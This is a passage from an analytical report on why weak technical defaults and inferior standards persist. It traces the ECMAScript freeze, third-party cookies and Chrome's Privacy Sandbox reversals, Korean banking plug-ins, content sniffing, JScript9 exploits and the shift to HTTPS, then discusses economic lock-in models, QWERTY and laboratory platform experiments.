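Netscape's collapse is harder to separate from Microsoft's dominance, because Microsoft did a lot to cause it. The collapse left the committee without its editor and without a large browser company pushing for a new edition. Microsoft's return in 2007 and 2008 was also partly a response to competition. Its executives had realised that neglecting Internet Explorer was a mistake, since it was losing users to Firefox and Google was preparing its own browser. A small revision might have been technically possible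 in 2003, but Microsoft would probably not have assigned anyone to write it.

JScript's dominance had a clearer effect on what web authors could use than on what Ecma could publish. If Ecma had approved ES4 in 2008, most authors would still have had to wait for Internet Explorer to support it. Mozilla foresaw this and planned a plug-in called ScreamingMonkey that would put a new JavaScript engine inside Microsoft's browser, but never completed it. Old browser versions were also an obstacle, and it took nearly ten years before authors could assume that every visitor's browser supported ES3.

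### The case for a stable base

Web scripting grew quickly while the standard did not change. In 2005, the designer Jesse James Garrett coined the name "Ajax" for the style of programming behind Gmail and Google Maps. Crockford turned part of ES3's syntax into JSON, the text format that most AI requests now use. Libraries, textbooks and programmers' habits built up around the unchanged language.

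Microsoft and Yahoo argued against ES4 by saying that so many people had adopted ES3 for Ajax programs that a drastic change could not be justified. Eich thought the same growth in use made change urgent, because ES3 would cope badly with the larger programs of the next ten years.

Developers wrote large programs in ES3, but they needed many workarounds, such as inventing their own ways to divide programs into modules. In May 2006, Google released a toolkit that let programmers write in Java and translated the result into JavaScript. A list of languages with such translators had 19 entries in January 2011 and more than 270 by 2018. Some were toys, but others had many users who evidently wanted something JavaScript did not offer.

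The stable core also gets too much credit for Ajax, which depended on browser features that Microsoft had added outside the formal standard. A modest revision in about 2003 would have kept old scripts working, just as ES5 did. Stability was a good reason to reject ES4's more radical changes, but it doesn't justify leaving the language without maintenance for ten years.

### How the freeze ended

Internet Explorer's share started to fall in June 2004. *IE's Market Share Drops, Security Gaffes To Blame* (2004), in the trade magazine CRN, called it the first marked drop since 1998. Apple had released Safari in 2003, and Mozilla released Firefox 1.0 in November 2004. In the seven months to December 2008, Internet Explorer's share fell about six points, from nearly 74 percent to 68, according to *Microsoft's browser sees notable decline in usage* (2009). Internet News' *Internet Explorer Loses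 Ground in 2009* (2010), Fortune's *Chrome explodes at the expense of IE* (2010) and The Next Web's *Chrome overtakes Internet Explorer as most used browser* (2012) cover the rest of the decline.

| Date | Internet Explorer | Largest rival | Measured by | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2004 (US) | 95.5% | Netscape and Mozilla, 3.5% | WebSideStory | CRN |
| Early 2005 | 89.9% | Firefox, 5.7% | WebSideStory | Bekker |
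| December 2009 | 63% | Firefox, 24.5% | Net Applications | Internet News |
| September 2010 | 49.9% | Firefox, 31.5% | StatCounter | Fortune |
| May 2012 | 32.1% | Chrome, 32.4% | StatCounter | The Next Web |

The direction is clear, but the firms measured different things. For September 2010, Net Applications still put Internet Explorer's share at almost 60 percent, ten points above StatCounter's figure. StatCounter counted page views, which gave more weight to people who browsed a lot.

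Chrome, which Google released in September 2008, led browser makers to compete mainly on speed. It ran scripts about ten times faster than Firefox in Google's own tests, but only about twice as fast in a set of tests from Apple. Browser makers could increase speed without breaking Eich's rules, because a faster browser still runs existing pages and a company can build one without anyone else's agreement. Microsoft responded by writing a new JavaScript engine for Internet Explorer 9.

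Meanwhile, programmers found ways to stop old browsers from holding them back. Libraries such as jQuery, which appeared in 2006, already hid many of the differences between browsers. A polyfill, a term that Remy Sharp coined in 2010, goes further by adding a missing feature to a browser. ES5, for example, introduced a command called `trim` that removes spaces from both ends of a piece of text. An author who wanted to use it everywhere could write:

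```js
if (!String.prototype.trim) {
  String.prototype.trim = function () {
    return this.replace(/^\s+|\s+$/g, "");
  };
}
```

The first line checks whether the browser lacks `trim`. If so, the rest supplies a version written in older JavaScript. Polyfills like this weakened Eich's third constraint, because programmers no longer had to wait for every browser to support a new command before using it. A polyfill cannot add new syntax such as `let` to an old browser, but a translator can rewrite a program that uses it into older code.

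Internet Explorer 6 was especially hard to get rid of. Many businesses had internal programs that worked only in that version, according to Computerwoche's *Microsoft can't wait for IE6 to die*, and some people with pirated copies of Windows XP feared that upgrading would reveal them to Microsoft. In 2009, a few YouTube engineers, without asking management, put a banner above videos telling visitors with the old browser that YouTube would be "phasing out support" soon. They had no plan to do so. In a passage quoted in Tsai's *A Conspiracy to Kill IE6*, Chris Zacharias, one of the engineers, explained that they kept the wording vague on purpose.

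Other Google teams assumed that management had approved the banner and added their own. Within a month, more than 10 percent of Internet Explorer 6 traffic had disappeared, according to TidBITS's *How Rogue YouTube Employees Killed Internet Explorer 6* (2019). Official policy followed in January 2010, when Google announced in *Modern browsers for modern applications* (2010) that Google Docs and Google Sites would begin dropping support for the browser. Google (2011) later limited support in its business applications to the current and previous major versions of four browsers.

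Microsoft also wanted people to stop using Internet Explorer 6. In March 2011 it opened a website to track the browser's decline, with a target of less than 1 percent of worldwide usage, according to CRN's *Microsoft Pushes For Discontinued Use Of Aging IE6 Browser* (2011). The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft on its Internet Explorer 6 browser* (2011) put worldwide usage at about 12 percent at the time, down nine points from a year earlier. Usage in the United States had fallen below 1 percent by January 2012, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Trumpets Internet Explorer 6's Impending Demise*. Worldwide usage was still 6.1 percent in July 2013, almost twelve years after the browser's release, according to *A Visual History*.

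### What never left

In 1999, the committee moved several obsolete features to an annex of ES3 that browser makers did not have to follow, hoping that browsers would eventually drop the features. Wirfs-Brock and Eich call this hope naive, because "some Web pages never go away". Browser makers kept the features, and the committee later made the annex compulsory for browsers.

It also added to the list. In the 1990s, some browsers did not understand scripts and would display the code as ordinary text. Authors prevented this by wrapping each script in the symbols that mark a comment in HTML, the language of web pages:

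```html
<script>
<!--
alert("Hi!");
-->
</script>
```

Browsers without JavaScript treated everything between `<!--` and `-->` as a comment and showed nothing, so browsers with JavaScript had to ignore these symbols and run the code between them. While ES4 was still under discussion, Pieters, who worked at Opera, reported that Internet Explorer, Firefox, Opera and Safari all treated `<!--` in a script as the start of a comment, although ECMA-262 did not mention it. This conflicted with E4X, in which the same symbols started an XML comment.

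Bynens (2014), in *HTML comments syntax must be documented*, asked the committee to write the rule down. The 2015 edition defined it in full, as WHATWG's *Sunsetting the JavaScript Standard* (2016) notes. In the current standard, TC39's *Annex B (normative) Additional ECMAScript Features for Web Browsers* tells programmers not to use HTML comment symbols in new scripts and forbids them in modules, a kind of script that did not exist in the 1990s. Browsers must still accept the symbols in all other scripts, although iter.ca's *JS HTML comments* says that no browser made in the past two decades would display the code without them.

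## What became of the early web's weak security defaults?

The JScript freeze is an imperfect precedent for weak safety defaults, because old comment symbols harm nobody and developers who waited ten years for a new edition of ECMAScript mostly lost convenience. A closer precedent for AI is the set of browser settings and habits from the same period that exposed people to tracking, fraud and hijacked computers. Some of these have lasted almost thirty years, and browser makers have nearly eliminated others.

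### Third-party cookies, 1994 to 2000

A web server ordinarily can't tell whether two requests came from the same browser, which makes a shopping basket hard to build. In 1994, Lou Montulli of Netscape solved this with the cookie, a short piece of text that a server sends to a browser and the browser sends back with later requests. If a shop's server sends `id=waldo`, the browser returns it on the next visit, and the shop can find the right basket.

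Cookies can also come from a site that the user never chose to visit. When a page on `news.example` contains an advertisement that the browser fetches from `ads.example`, the advertising company can send its own cookie, called a third-party cookie, with the advertisement. If the company supplies advertisements to a thousand other sites, the browser sends the same cookie back when it loads them, usually with the address of the page, and the company can compile a list of what that person reads.

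The IETF formed a small group to standardise cookies in December 1995. Within about two months, the group noticed that companies could in theory use third-party cookies to build profiles, though it was barely aware that advertising networks existed. Koen Holtman, a Dutch member, had worked this out, and he persuaded the others that Europeans would object. The resulting standard, RFC 2109, was published in February 1997 and required browsers to reject third-party cookies or make them an option that was off by default.

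Netscape and Microsoft left third-party cookies on by default. In March 1997, Dwight Merriman of the advertising network DoubleClick told the IETF's working group that "99% of the population will see no reason to change the default", so turning the cookies off by default was much the same as banning them. Other participants replied that networks could still deliver advertisements without tracking anyone. But advertisers would pay more for advertisements aimed at particular people, and third-party cookies were the easiest way to aim them.

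Merriman was probably right about users. In 2001, WebSideStory found that people rejected fewer than 1 percent of cookies in over a billion page views. The low rate doesn't show that users were happy with tracking, because many had never heard of cookies, and anyone who refused all of them could not use most shopping sites.

The browser makers had a commercial reason to side with DoubleClick. They gave their browsers away and sold server software to companies that ran websites, many of which wanted targeted advertising. David Kristol, who edited RFC 2109, concluded that the browser makers had listened to their paying customers. Netscape added a setting for refusing third-party cookies, but users had to find it and turn it on.

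RFC 2109 also had an unrelated defect. It added new fields to cookies, and when Holtman tested them, Internet Explorer 3 misread one of the fields as the cookie itself and sent back the cookie's lifetime instead of its contents. The group did not publish a corrected format, RFC 2965, until October 2000. By then, few browsers supported the new cookies and few websites sent them, so neither browser makers nor websites had a reason to adopt them, which fits Eich's browser game theory well.

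It does not explain why the privacy rule failed. Any browser maker could have applied that rule to Netscape's original cookies alone, without the others' cooperation. Apple did so in 2003, when the first version of Safari refused cookies from sites the user had not visited. In 2011, the IETF replaced RFC 2965 with a description of how cookies worked in practice, and left each browser maker to decide how to handle third-party cookies.

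### Google's reversals on Chrome

Apple made its money from computers, so it lost little by annoying advertisers, and in 2020 it blocked all third-party cookies in Safari. Mozilla's Firefox began blocking cookies from known trackers by default in 2019. It now also partitions the remaining third-party cookies, which gives a third party a separate cookie for each site a person visits. The advertising company in the example would see one identifier on the news site and a different one on a shopping site, with no easy way to connect them. A login button or video player from another company can still remember its settings within each site.

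Google, whose main business is advertising, announced in January 2020 that it would phase out third-party cookies in Chrome. It planned to replace them with the Privacy Sandbox, a set of new browser features. With one of these, Topics, Chrome itself would work out a person's interests from recent browsing and tell advertisers a few of them, so that advertisers would not have to follow the person from site to site. The plan changed repeatedly, as a timeline by Beugin, Barford and McDaniel (2026), in *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs*, shows:

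| Date | Google's position on third-party cookies |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Chrome will stop supporting them within two years |
| July 2022 | They will go in the second half of 2024 |
| January 2024 | Chrome restricts them for 1 percent of users |
| April 2024 | They will not go by the end of 2024 |
| July 2024 | They will stay, but Chrome will ask users to choose |
| April 2025 | They will stay, and Chrome will not ask |
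| October 2025 | They will stay, and most of the Privacy Sandbox will go |

Meyer (2024), in *Google’s cookie plan crumbles after regulators and advertisers refuse to bite*, blamed outside resistance. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had been investigating since January 2021. It was concerned that the change would hurt rival advertising companies more than Google, which learns a lot about people from its own services. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the authority ordered a pause just as Google was ready for the full phase-out. In trying to protect competition, the authority helped preserve a weak privacy default.

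Google's own explanation was vaguer. In *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*, Chavez (2025) cited "divergent perspectives" among publishers, developers, regulators and advertisers. He pointed out that Chrome's Incognito mode already blocked third-party cookies by default and that other users could block them in the settings. Users could still do this in October 2026, when the Ukrainian news site InternetUA explained how in *У Chrome можна вимкнути активність у вебі та блокувати сторонні cookie* (2026).

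*The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) tracked websites' use of ten Privacy Sandbox features in the meantime, using software that visited the 10,000 most popular sites every week from June 2025 to January 2026. Partitioned cookies, which Chrome supports as an option, appeared on about half of the sites where the software had accepted cookies. In the final week, only two of the other nine features appeared on more than a tenth. Another, Shared Storage, had fallen from about 20 percent of sites in June to almost none. Advertising companies had little reason to rebuild their systems while the old cookies still worked. Beugin and colleagues found that use of most features had stopped growing before Google gave up its deadline.

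Grib and colleagues also visited the same sites with Firefox. Third parties set ordinary cookies on about 70 percent of sites in Chrome and partitioned cookies on about the same percentage in Firefox. Most of these companies evidently stayed when a browser imposed the safer default, although the researchers did not measure how much advertising revenue the companies lost. Partitioning was optional in Chrome, and even Google's advertising business made little use of it there. DoubleClick, which Google had bought in 2008, set partitioned cookies on about 12 percent of sites and ordinary ones on about 55 percent.

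European law required companies to ask people for consent to tracking. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, doubted that this protected people much, because many click "I agree" on any statement a website shows them. Refusing can also take more work than accepting. Grib and colleagues' software could accept cookies on at least 3,209 sites each week but could refuse them on no more than 2,199, partly because some sites hid the option to refuse behind extra menus or charged for it.

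### South Korea's banking plug-ins

In South Korea, a weak default began as a security measure. Until 2000, US export rules limited most browsers sold abroad to 40-bit encryption keys, which an attacker could find by trying them all. The Korea Information Security Agency therefore developed a stronger national cipher, SEED, in 1998. Browsers did not include it, so banks supplied it as a plug-in. As Internet Explorer displaced Netscape, banks came to rely on ActiveX, whose components had access to the user's files.

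The Electronic Signatures Act, which took effect in July 1999, created accredited digital certificates that customers could use to sign transactions. The certificates also required plug-ins. Regulators made them compulsory for online banking in the early 2000s and, by 2006, for online card purchases of 300,000 won (about $300) or more.

The original reason for the plug-ins soon disappeared. The United States relaxed its export rules in January 2000, and ordinary browsers could then offer strong encryption almost everywhere. In 2005, the IETF published a way to use SEED in standard encrypted connections. But Korean banks had built their systems around ActiveX, so their customers still needed Windows and Internet Explorer. Customers also got used to approving any program a web page tried to install, a habit attackers could exploit. Keechang Kim, a law professor, sued one of the certificate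 issuers for not supporting other browsers, but lost in the Supreme Court in 2009.

The government acted after President Park Geun-hye complained in March 2014 that Chinese fans of a Korean television drama could not buy the heroine's coat from Korean websites. Regulators dropped the certificate requirement for card purchases that May and for online banking in March 2015. In December 2020, a revised Electronic Signatures Act ended the certificates' special legal status.

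Repealing the rules freed banks to use something other than ActiveX, but it did not give them a reason to rebuild systems that worked. Many banks replaced their ActiveX controls with ordinary Windows programs, such as firewalls and tools meant to stop criminals from recording keystrokes, and customers still had to install them to log in. In 2025, researchers from KAIST and other Korean institutions examined seven of these programs and found 19 vulnerabilities.

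### Guessing what a file is

A server labels each file it sends as a web page, a picture, plain text and so on. In the 1990s, many servers used the wrong labels. Internet Explorer would inspect the start of a file and sometimes override its label, a practice called content sniffing. Because mislabeled pages then worked in Internet Explorer, web developers had no reason to correct the labels, and other browser makers had to guess file types in similar ways.

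Guessing a file's type was dangerous on sites that accepted files from strangers. Adam Barth, Juan Caballero and Dawn Song demonstrated this in 2009 with a website that academics used to review conference papers. An author could upload a file that the site accepted as a paper but that also contained web page code. When a reviewer opened it in Internet Explorer 7, the browser would treat it as a web page and run the author's script with the reviewer's permissions. The script could then submit a glowing review of the paper.

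Barth and his colleagues proposed that browsers keep guessing file types, because too many sites relied on it, but never reinterpret a harmless type of file as one that can run scripts. Google used their method in Chrome, and WHATWG now maintains a standard for how browsers should guess. Microsoft added an instruction called `nosniff` to Internet Explorer 8, which lets sites tell the browser to trust their labels. Browsers still guess by default, but in a narrower and much safer way.

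### The JScript engine after Internet Explorer

Microsoft retired Internet Explorer on most versions of Windows 10 in June 2022. The browser's two script engines, the original JScript and JScript9, which Microsoft had written for Internet Explorer 9, stayed in Windows. TechSpot explains that they stayed because other companies' programs also used JScript.

That October, North Korean hackers sent South Koreans a Word document about the deadly crowd crush in Seoul's Itaewon district. The document made Word download a web page and display it with Internet Explorer's components, and a flaw in JScript9 let the hackers run their own code even if the victim never used the browser. In 2024, the same group broke into an advertising company's server and used it to send malicious code to the pop-up advertisements in a free Korean program. The program displayed them with JScript9, so the code ran without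 anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed both flaws, but the people at risk could not easily have known that they were still running parts of Internet Explorer.

Microsoft then announced, in *JScript9Legacy scripting engine now enabled by default* (Shankar, 2025), that Windows 11 would use a new engine, JScript9Legacy, for everything that had previously used JScript, starting with version 24H2. Shankar said the new engine offered better protection against attacks such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run inside someone else's page. JScript9Legacy is a descendant of JScript9, which the North Korean group had attacked, so Microsoft kept the old technology and improved it. BetaNews' *Windows scripting* noted that earlier versions of Windows would not get the change.

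Even this modest change broke programs. François, an administrator on the software company MEGA's community forum, reported that the switch, which he linked to the vulnerability CVE-2024-43584, stopped the company's HOPEX product from working properly. He advised customers to edit a Windows setting to bring back the old engine, which restored compatibility but also the weaker default. In June 2026, four years after the browser's retirement, Microsoft's *JScript global definitions and execution context might not persist across scripts* (2026) described another problem, in which a program that loads several scripts may fail because the new engine does not keep what the earlier ones defined.

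### How HTTPS replaced HTTP

The early web also sent almost everything unencrypted. Anyone who controls part of the network between a reader and a website, such as the owner of a café's wifi, can read or change a page sent over plain HTTP. HTTPS prevents this by encrypting the connection. It also requires the site to present a certificate, in which an organisation called a certification authority vouches for the site's identity. Netscape introduced HTTPS in 1994, but for twenty years most sites used it only for passwords and payments, if at all.

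The shift from HTTP to HTTPS was quick once it began. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for 30 to 45 percent of page visits in Chrome in 2015, depending on the operating system, and 95 to 99 percent by about 2020.

Several measures coincided with the rise, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Google had started to favour HTTPS sites slightly in its search results in 2014. In late 2015, the non-profit Let's Encrypt began giving away certificates, along with software to renew them automatically. Certificates had previously cost money and taken some effort to install. Browser makers started to reserve some features for HTTPS pages, such as asking for the user's location. In 2017, Chrome began marking HTTP pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "Not Secure", and in July 2018 it extended the label to all HTTP pages.

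Progress mostly stopped after 2020. Much of the remaining HTTP traffic went to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Many routers use the same address, 192.168.0.1, so no authority can certify that it belongs to one owner. On public sites, the obstacle was often neglect. Thompson and colleagues found that many companies used HTTP only to forward visitors to an HTTPS page. An attacker could exploit that step, but visitors never saw a warning because the browser left the HTTP address before it could show one. These companies were not locked in, as this report defines the term, because the change was fairly easy and they could make it on their own.

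Google had offered a stricter setting since 2022, in which Chrome tried HTTPS first and asked permission before using HTTP. A default that asked about one page in every fifty would have annoyed people, so Google exempted private addresses and stopped Chrome from asking repeatedly about sites a person visited regularly. In a test on a small percentage of users, the median user saw less than one warning a week, and 95 percent saw fewer than three.

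In April 2026, Google planned to turn the setting on for the more than one billion people who had chosen Chrome's enhanced protection. It released Chrome 154, with the warning on by default, on 22 September, according to the Japanese software site 窓の杜's *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に* (2026). A month later, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues confirmed in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (2026) that the warning covered all users. They explained that people often overlooked the old label, which appeared only after the insecure connection had exposed them. When HTTP was common, though, a label was the strongest warning Chrome could give without making the web unpleasant to use.

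### Which defaults lasted

The need to keep old pages and programs working was the main obstacle to ending content sniffing and removing the JScript engine. In both cases, browser and system makers reduced the danger while keeping the old behaviour. Compatibility was a weaker obstacle to blocking third-party cookies, since Safari and Firefox blocked them and their users could still use the web. The difference was that those browsers' makers had less advertising revenue to protect than Google did.

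Hardly anyone profited from unencrypted web pages. Site owners disliked the cost and trouble of HTTPS, and free certificates removed most of both. Third-party cookies, however, were valuable to the companies that would have had to replace them, and the people being tracked did not pay for the software. Korean banks were in a similar position, because their customers installed the software and bore much of the risk.

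Google made HTTPS the default only after nearly all public sites had adopted it, when a warning would interrupt few people. With cookies, it set a deadline first and hoped that advertisers would adopt the Privacy Sandbox in time. But it kept moving the deadline, and advertisers had little to gain by switching before their competitors. A firm date might have worked better, but the British competition authority limited Google's freedom to set one.

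A dominant browser could therefore speed up a safer default or hold it back. Apple could protect people from third-party cookies in Safari but not in Chrome. Google could get almost every website to respond to a new rule if it was willing to enforce it. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting certification authorities' P-256 keys, a widely used type, on 15 March 2027. Sites that depend on those keys have just over three months to get new certificates, or Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning.

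## Why do inferior standards and weak defaults persist?

Economists and security researchers have described three causes that can keep an inferior standard or a weak default in use. One is the network effect. Another is inertia, which keeps people on a default setting even when they could easily change it alone. The third is that software companies have commercial reasons to release weak settings in the first place. Advertising revenue helps explain why Google kept third-party cookies in Chrome, but nobody made money from the odd behaviour of `==` or from comment symbols in scripts. The causes often occur together, but they call for different remedies. Getting everyone to move at once, for instance, doesn't help with a setting that each person could already change alone.

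### How a small lead can decide a market

A technology can become more attractive with each new user, unlike hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive once builders have used the best sites for dams. The economist W. Brian Arthur studied such technologies in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), where he imagined an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. If one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone ends up driving on it. Nobody can predict which side will win, and it need not be the better one.

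The model he built from this idea became well known through *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In it, people arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them, called R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, called S, naturally prefer B. They arrive in random order and keep what they choose. Each person's payoff is a fixed amount plus a bonus for every earlier user of the same technology:

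| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R | `aR + r × nA` | `bR + r × nB` |
| S | `aS + s × nA` | `bS + s × nB` |

`nA` and `nB` are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B. `r` and `s` are the bonuses that R and S people get for each person who has already chosen the same option. R people prefer A at the start because `aR` is larger than `bR`, and S people prefer B because `bS` is larger than `aS`.

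An S person will nevertheless choose A if its payoff is higher, which happens when:

`nA − nB > (bS − aS) / s`

Similarly, an R person will choose B when:

`nB − nA > (aR − bR) / r`

Once either technology's lead is large enough, every newcomer chooses that technology, so its lead can only grow. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online explanation of the mathematics, calls this threshold "a point of no return".

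Suppose that A and B are file formats, and that each earlier user of a format adds 2 points to its value for everyone. Before counting other users, R people get 10 points from A and 5 from B, while S people get 4 from A and 15 from B. B is better on average, at 10 points against 7. An S person will switch to A once A has at least 6 more users than B, because the lead must exceed (15 − 4) / 2 = 5.5. An R person will switch to B once B has at least 3 more users than A, because the lead must exceed (10 − 5) / 2 = 2.5.

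Now suppose that seven of the first eight arrivals happen to be R people, and only the third is an S:

| Arrival | Type | Earlier users of A and B | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | R | 0 and 0 | 10 | 5 | A |
| 3rd | S | 2 and 0 | 8 | 15 | B |
| 8th | R | 6 and 1 | 22 | 7 | A |
| 9th | S | 7 and 1 | 18 | 17 | A |
| 10th | S | 8 and 1 | 20 | 17 | A |

The ninth person would have preferred B in an empty market but chooses A because it leads by 6. Everyone after that also chooses A. If the eighth person had been an S, B would still have been worth 17 points to them against 16 for A, and the race would have continued.

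A wins this race a third of the time. Until somebody wins, A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each arrival, so its average over many repetitions stays at zero. The race ends with A's lead at 6 with probability `p`, or at −3 with probability `1 − p`, so `6p − 3(1 − p) = 0` and `p` is one third. In general, A's chance of winning is the lead that B needs divided by the sum of the leads that A and B need. A strong preference for the better technology makes a bad outcome less likely but does not rule it out.

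Nobody in the example makes a mistake. The result also becomes harder to reverse with each arrival, because A's advantage for an S person is 1 point at the ninth arrival, 3 at the tenth and 5 at the eleventh. A subsidy of 2 points for choosing B would have changed the ninth person's choice but not the tenth's. Arthur therefore concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge an established technology.

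The model is deliberately simple. Nobody owns either technology, so no company can cut prices, bundle its product with something else or make deals with distributors, as Microsoft did with Internet Explorer. Adopters cannot wait and do not look ahead. The two technologies can share the market if the benefit of extra users eventually levels off. Because adopters keep what they chose, the model explains why newcomers join the leader but not why existing users fail to leave it together.

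### When nobody wants to move first

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 that users can stay with an old technology even when all of them would gain from moving to a new one. Economists call this excess inertia. It can happen when users do not know how much others want to move.

Heggedal, Helland and Joslin (2016), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, tested a two-person version in a laboratory. Each participant received a random number between 0 and 10, which represented the value of the new technology to them, and could not see the other person's number. They could move immediately, or wait and see what the other did. Nobody could move back. The payoffs were:

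| | The other person stays | The other person moves |
|---|---|---|
| You stay | 7 | 5 |
| You move | Your number | Your number + 2 |

Suppose both people have the number 5.5. They would get 7.5 points each by moving together and 7 each by staying. But someone who moves first does not know whether the other will follow. People with numbers above 3 will follow, so the chance of being followed is 70 percent, and the expected payoff from moving first is 0.7 × 7.5 + 0.3 × 5.5 = 6.9 points. In the theory's solution, people move first only if their number is above 6, so someone who waits has a 40 percent chance of seeing the other person move. The expected payoff from waiting is 0.4 × 7.5 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.2 points. Both therefore wait and get 7 points each.

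Among participants who the theory predicted would copy their partner, roughly nine in ten moved after their partner moved, and slightly more than nine in ten stayed if their partner stayed. Participants were less willing to lead. With the payoffs above, moving was the better choice for people with numbers above 7 whatever their partner did, and they moved first 92 percent of the time. When the researchers halved the payoff for moving alone, equally keen people moved first only 71 percent of the time, although the theory predicted that almost all of them would.

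In one further session, 20 students could make non-binding announcements of their intentions before choosing. When both people in a pair wanted the new technology, they nearly always moved to it. Standards committees may help in the same way, by letting companies find out that their competitors also want a change. In the researchers' analysis, by contrast, compensating people who moved when their partner did not made the overall result worse, as did subsidising joint moves.

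Outside the laboratory, moving to a new standard usually takes years. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, pointed out that the first people to leave an established technology bear most of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else. Eich's browser game theory describes the same problem for a browser that adds a feature alone. But Farrell and Saloner also found that network effects can make a market change too quickly, because people may rush to a new standard without considering those they leave stranded on the old one. They called this "excess momentum".

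### The dispute over QWERTY

Economists have argued for decades about whether real markets get stuck in this way, and their favourite example is the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) traced the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his machine to stop its metal typebars from jamming. The arms maker E. Remington and Sons took over manufacturing in 1873 and finished the design. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 machines with this keyboard.

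Other companies soon made typewriters without typebars, which did not need Sholes's arrangement. Some used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row contained the letters DHIATENSOR. Those ten letters can spell more than 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

David's explanation was touch typing, which people developed in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and students wanted to learn the layout that employers had. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily learn a new layout, so manufacturers adopted Remington's. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early "on the wrong system".

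The last part depends on how much better a different keyboard would be. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented the best-known alternative in 1932, and the US Navy tested it in 1944. MIT's *The Dvorak Keyboard* reports that fourteen typists needed an average of 52 hours to regain their old speed on the new layout, and by the end of the study were typing 74 percent faster than they had on QWERTY. David cited the Navy's claim that the improvement would pay for the retraining within ten days of full-time work.

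Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. They distrusted the Navy study, partly because Dvorak was connected with it, and gave more weight to a test that Earle Strong ran for the US government in 1956. Typists in that test needed more than 25 days of four-hour sessions to match their old QWERTY speed on Dvorak's keyboard. They also cited three later ergonomics studies that found Dvorak's layout 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent faster.

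A typist who becomes 74 percent faster recovers 52 hours of training time in about 70 hours of work, or nine working days, which is close to the Navy's claim. If the gain is only 5 percent, it takes 1,040 hours to make up for the same training, or about half a year of full-time typing. With Strong's longer training period, it takes about a year. Most experienced typists would then be sensible to stay with QWERTY, and few employers would pay for retraining when a typist could take the new skill to another job.

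The small figures seem more credible than the Navy's, so QWERTY is at most a mild case of lock-in, though a beginner might still do slightly better with another layout. Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* that QWERTY was an efficient design rather than an accident, and that it may have lasted for reasons unrelated to its early lead.

By then the QWERTY story had long been repeated outside economics. Reason's *typing errors* (1996) collected examples of writers who treated it as established fact, including a Los Angeles Times journalist who used it to predict that the internet would probably adopt the wrong standard. One disputed example cannot support a general rule that markets choose badly. But its weakness does not refute Arthur's model, which shows only that markets can get stuck with an inferior standard, not how often they do.

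### Markets in the laboratory

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tried to avoid the historical argument by creating markets in which one platform was definitely better. According to HKUST (2010), the university where Hossain worked, 80 participants played in groups of four. Each market lasted 15 periods. For the first five, participants could use only one platform, usually the worse one. A competitor then appeared, and everyone chose a platform in each remaining period.

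In *Platform Selection in the Lab*, Heggedal and Helland (2014) put people in groups of four, with two members of one type and two of another, like buyers and sellers. Each person benefited from having more of the other type on the same platform. In one version, after subtracting an access fee, everyone got 9 points if the whole group used the better platform and 7 if it used the worse one. Someone who left the worse platform without the others got only 1 point, so nobody had an incentive to move alone even though everyone would gain by moving together.

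Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes Hossain and Morgan's summary that in sixty markets their participants "never got stuck on the inferior platform". When the better platform arrived late and charged more, it took four periods to reach 90 percent of users. When the worse one arrived late, it attracted some people for about two periods because it was new. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of getting stuck was "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace".

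Later experiments suggested this was too confident. Heggedal and Helland first repeated the original experiments with new participants and got almost the same result. They then raised a single payoff. In the version above, a person on the worse platform now got 19 points instead of 8 if both members of the other type were there and the person had no competitor of their own type. This change could not benefit the whole group, and everyone still did best by moving to the better platform together. But in the last ten periods, participants chose the better platform less than 30 percent of the time.

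In these experiments, giving the worse platform an initial monopoly also reduced the probability that someone would later choose the better one. The reduction was 11 percentage points with the raised payoff and 9 with the original payoffs, although the second estimate is less certain. Even so, people did not settle on the worse platform. With the raised payoff, they changed their choice between periods 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent in the original version. Heggedal and Helland therefore described the result as a failure to coordinate rather than as another QWERTY.

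Markets do not always settle on a single platform. *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) found that they did when one platform was better for everyone. Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* (2012) reports that two platforms survived only when each type of participant had a strong enough reason to prefer a different one. The article gives dating sites as a real-world example, since a site for Jewish users can do well beside a much larger general one.

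All these experiments made it easy to leave the worse platform. The groups were small, participants could read the payoffs in a table, and changing platform cost nothing beyond any difference in fees. Web developers and their visitors in 2003 had none of these advantages. The experiments are good evidence that an early lead alone does not trap people who know what they are missing and can leave freely, but they are much weaker evidence about software that other software depends on.

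### Settings that nobody chooses

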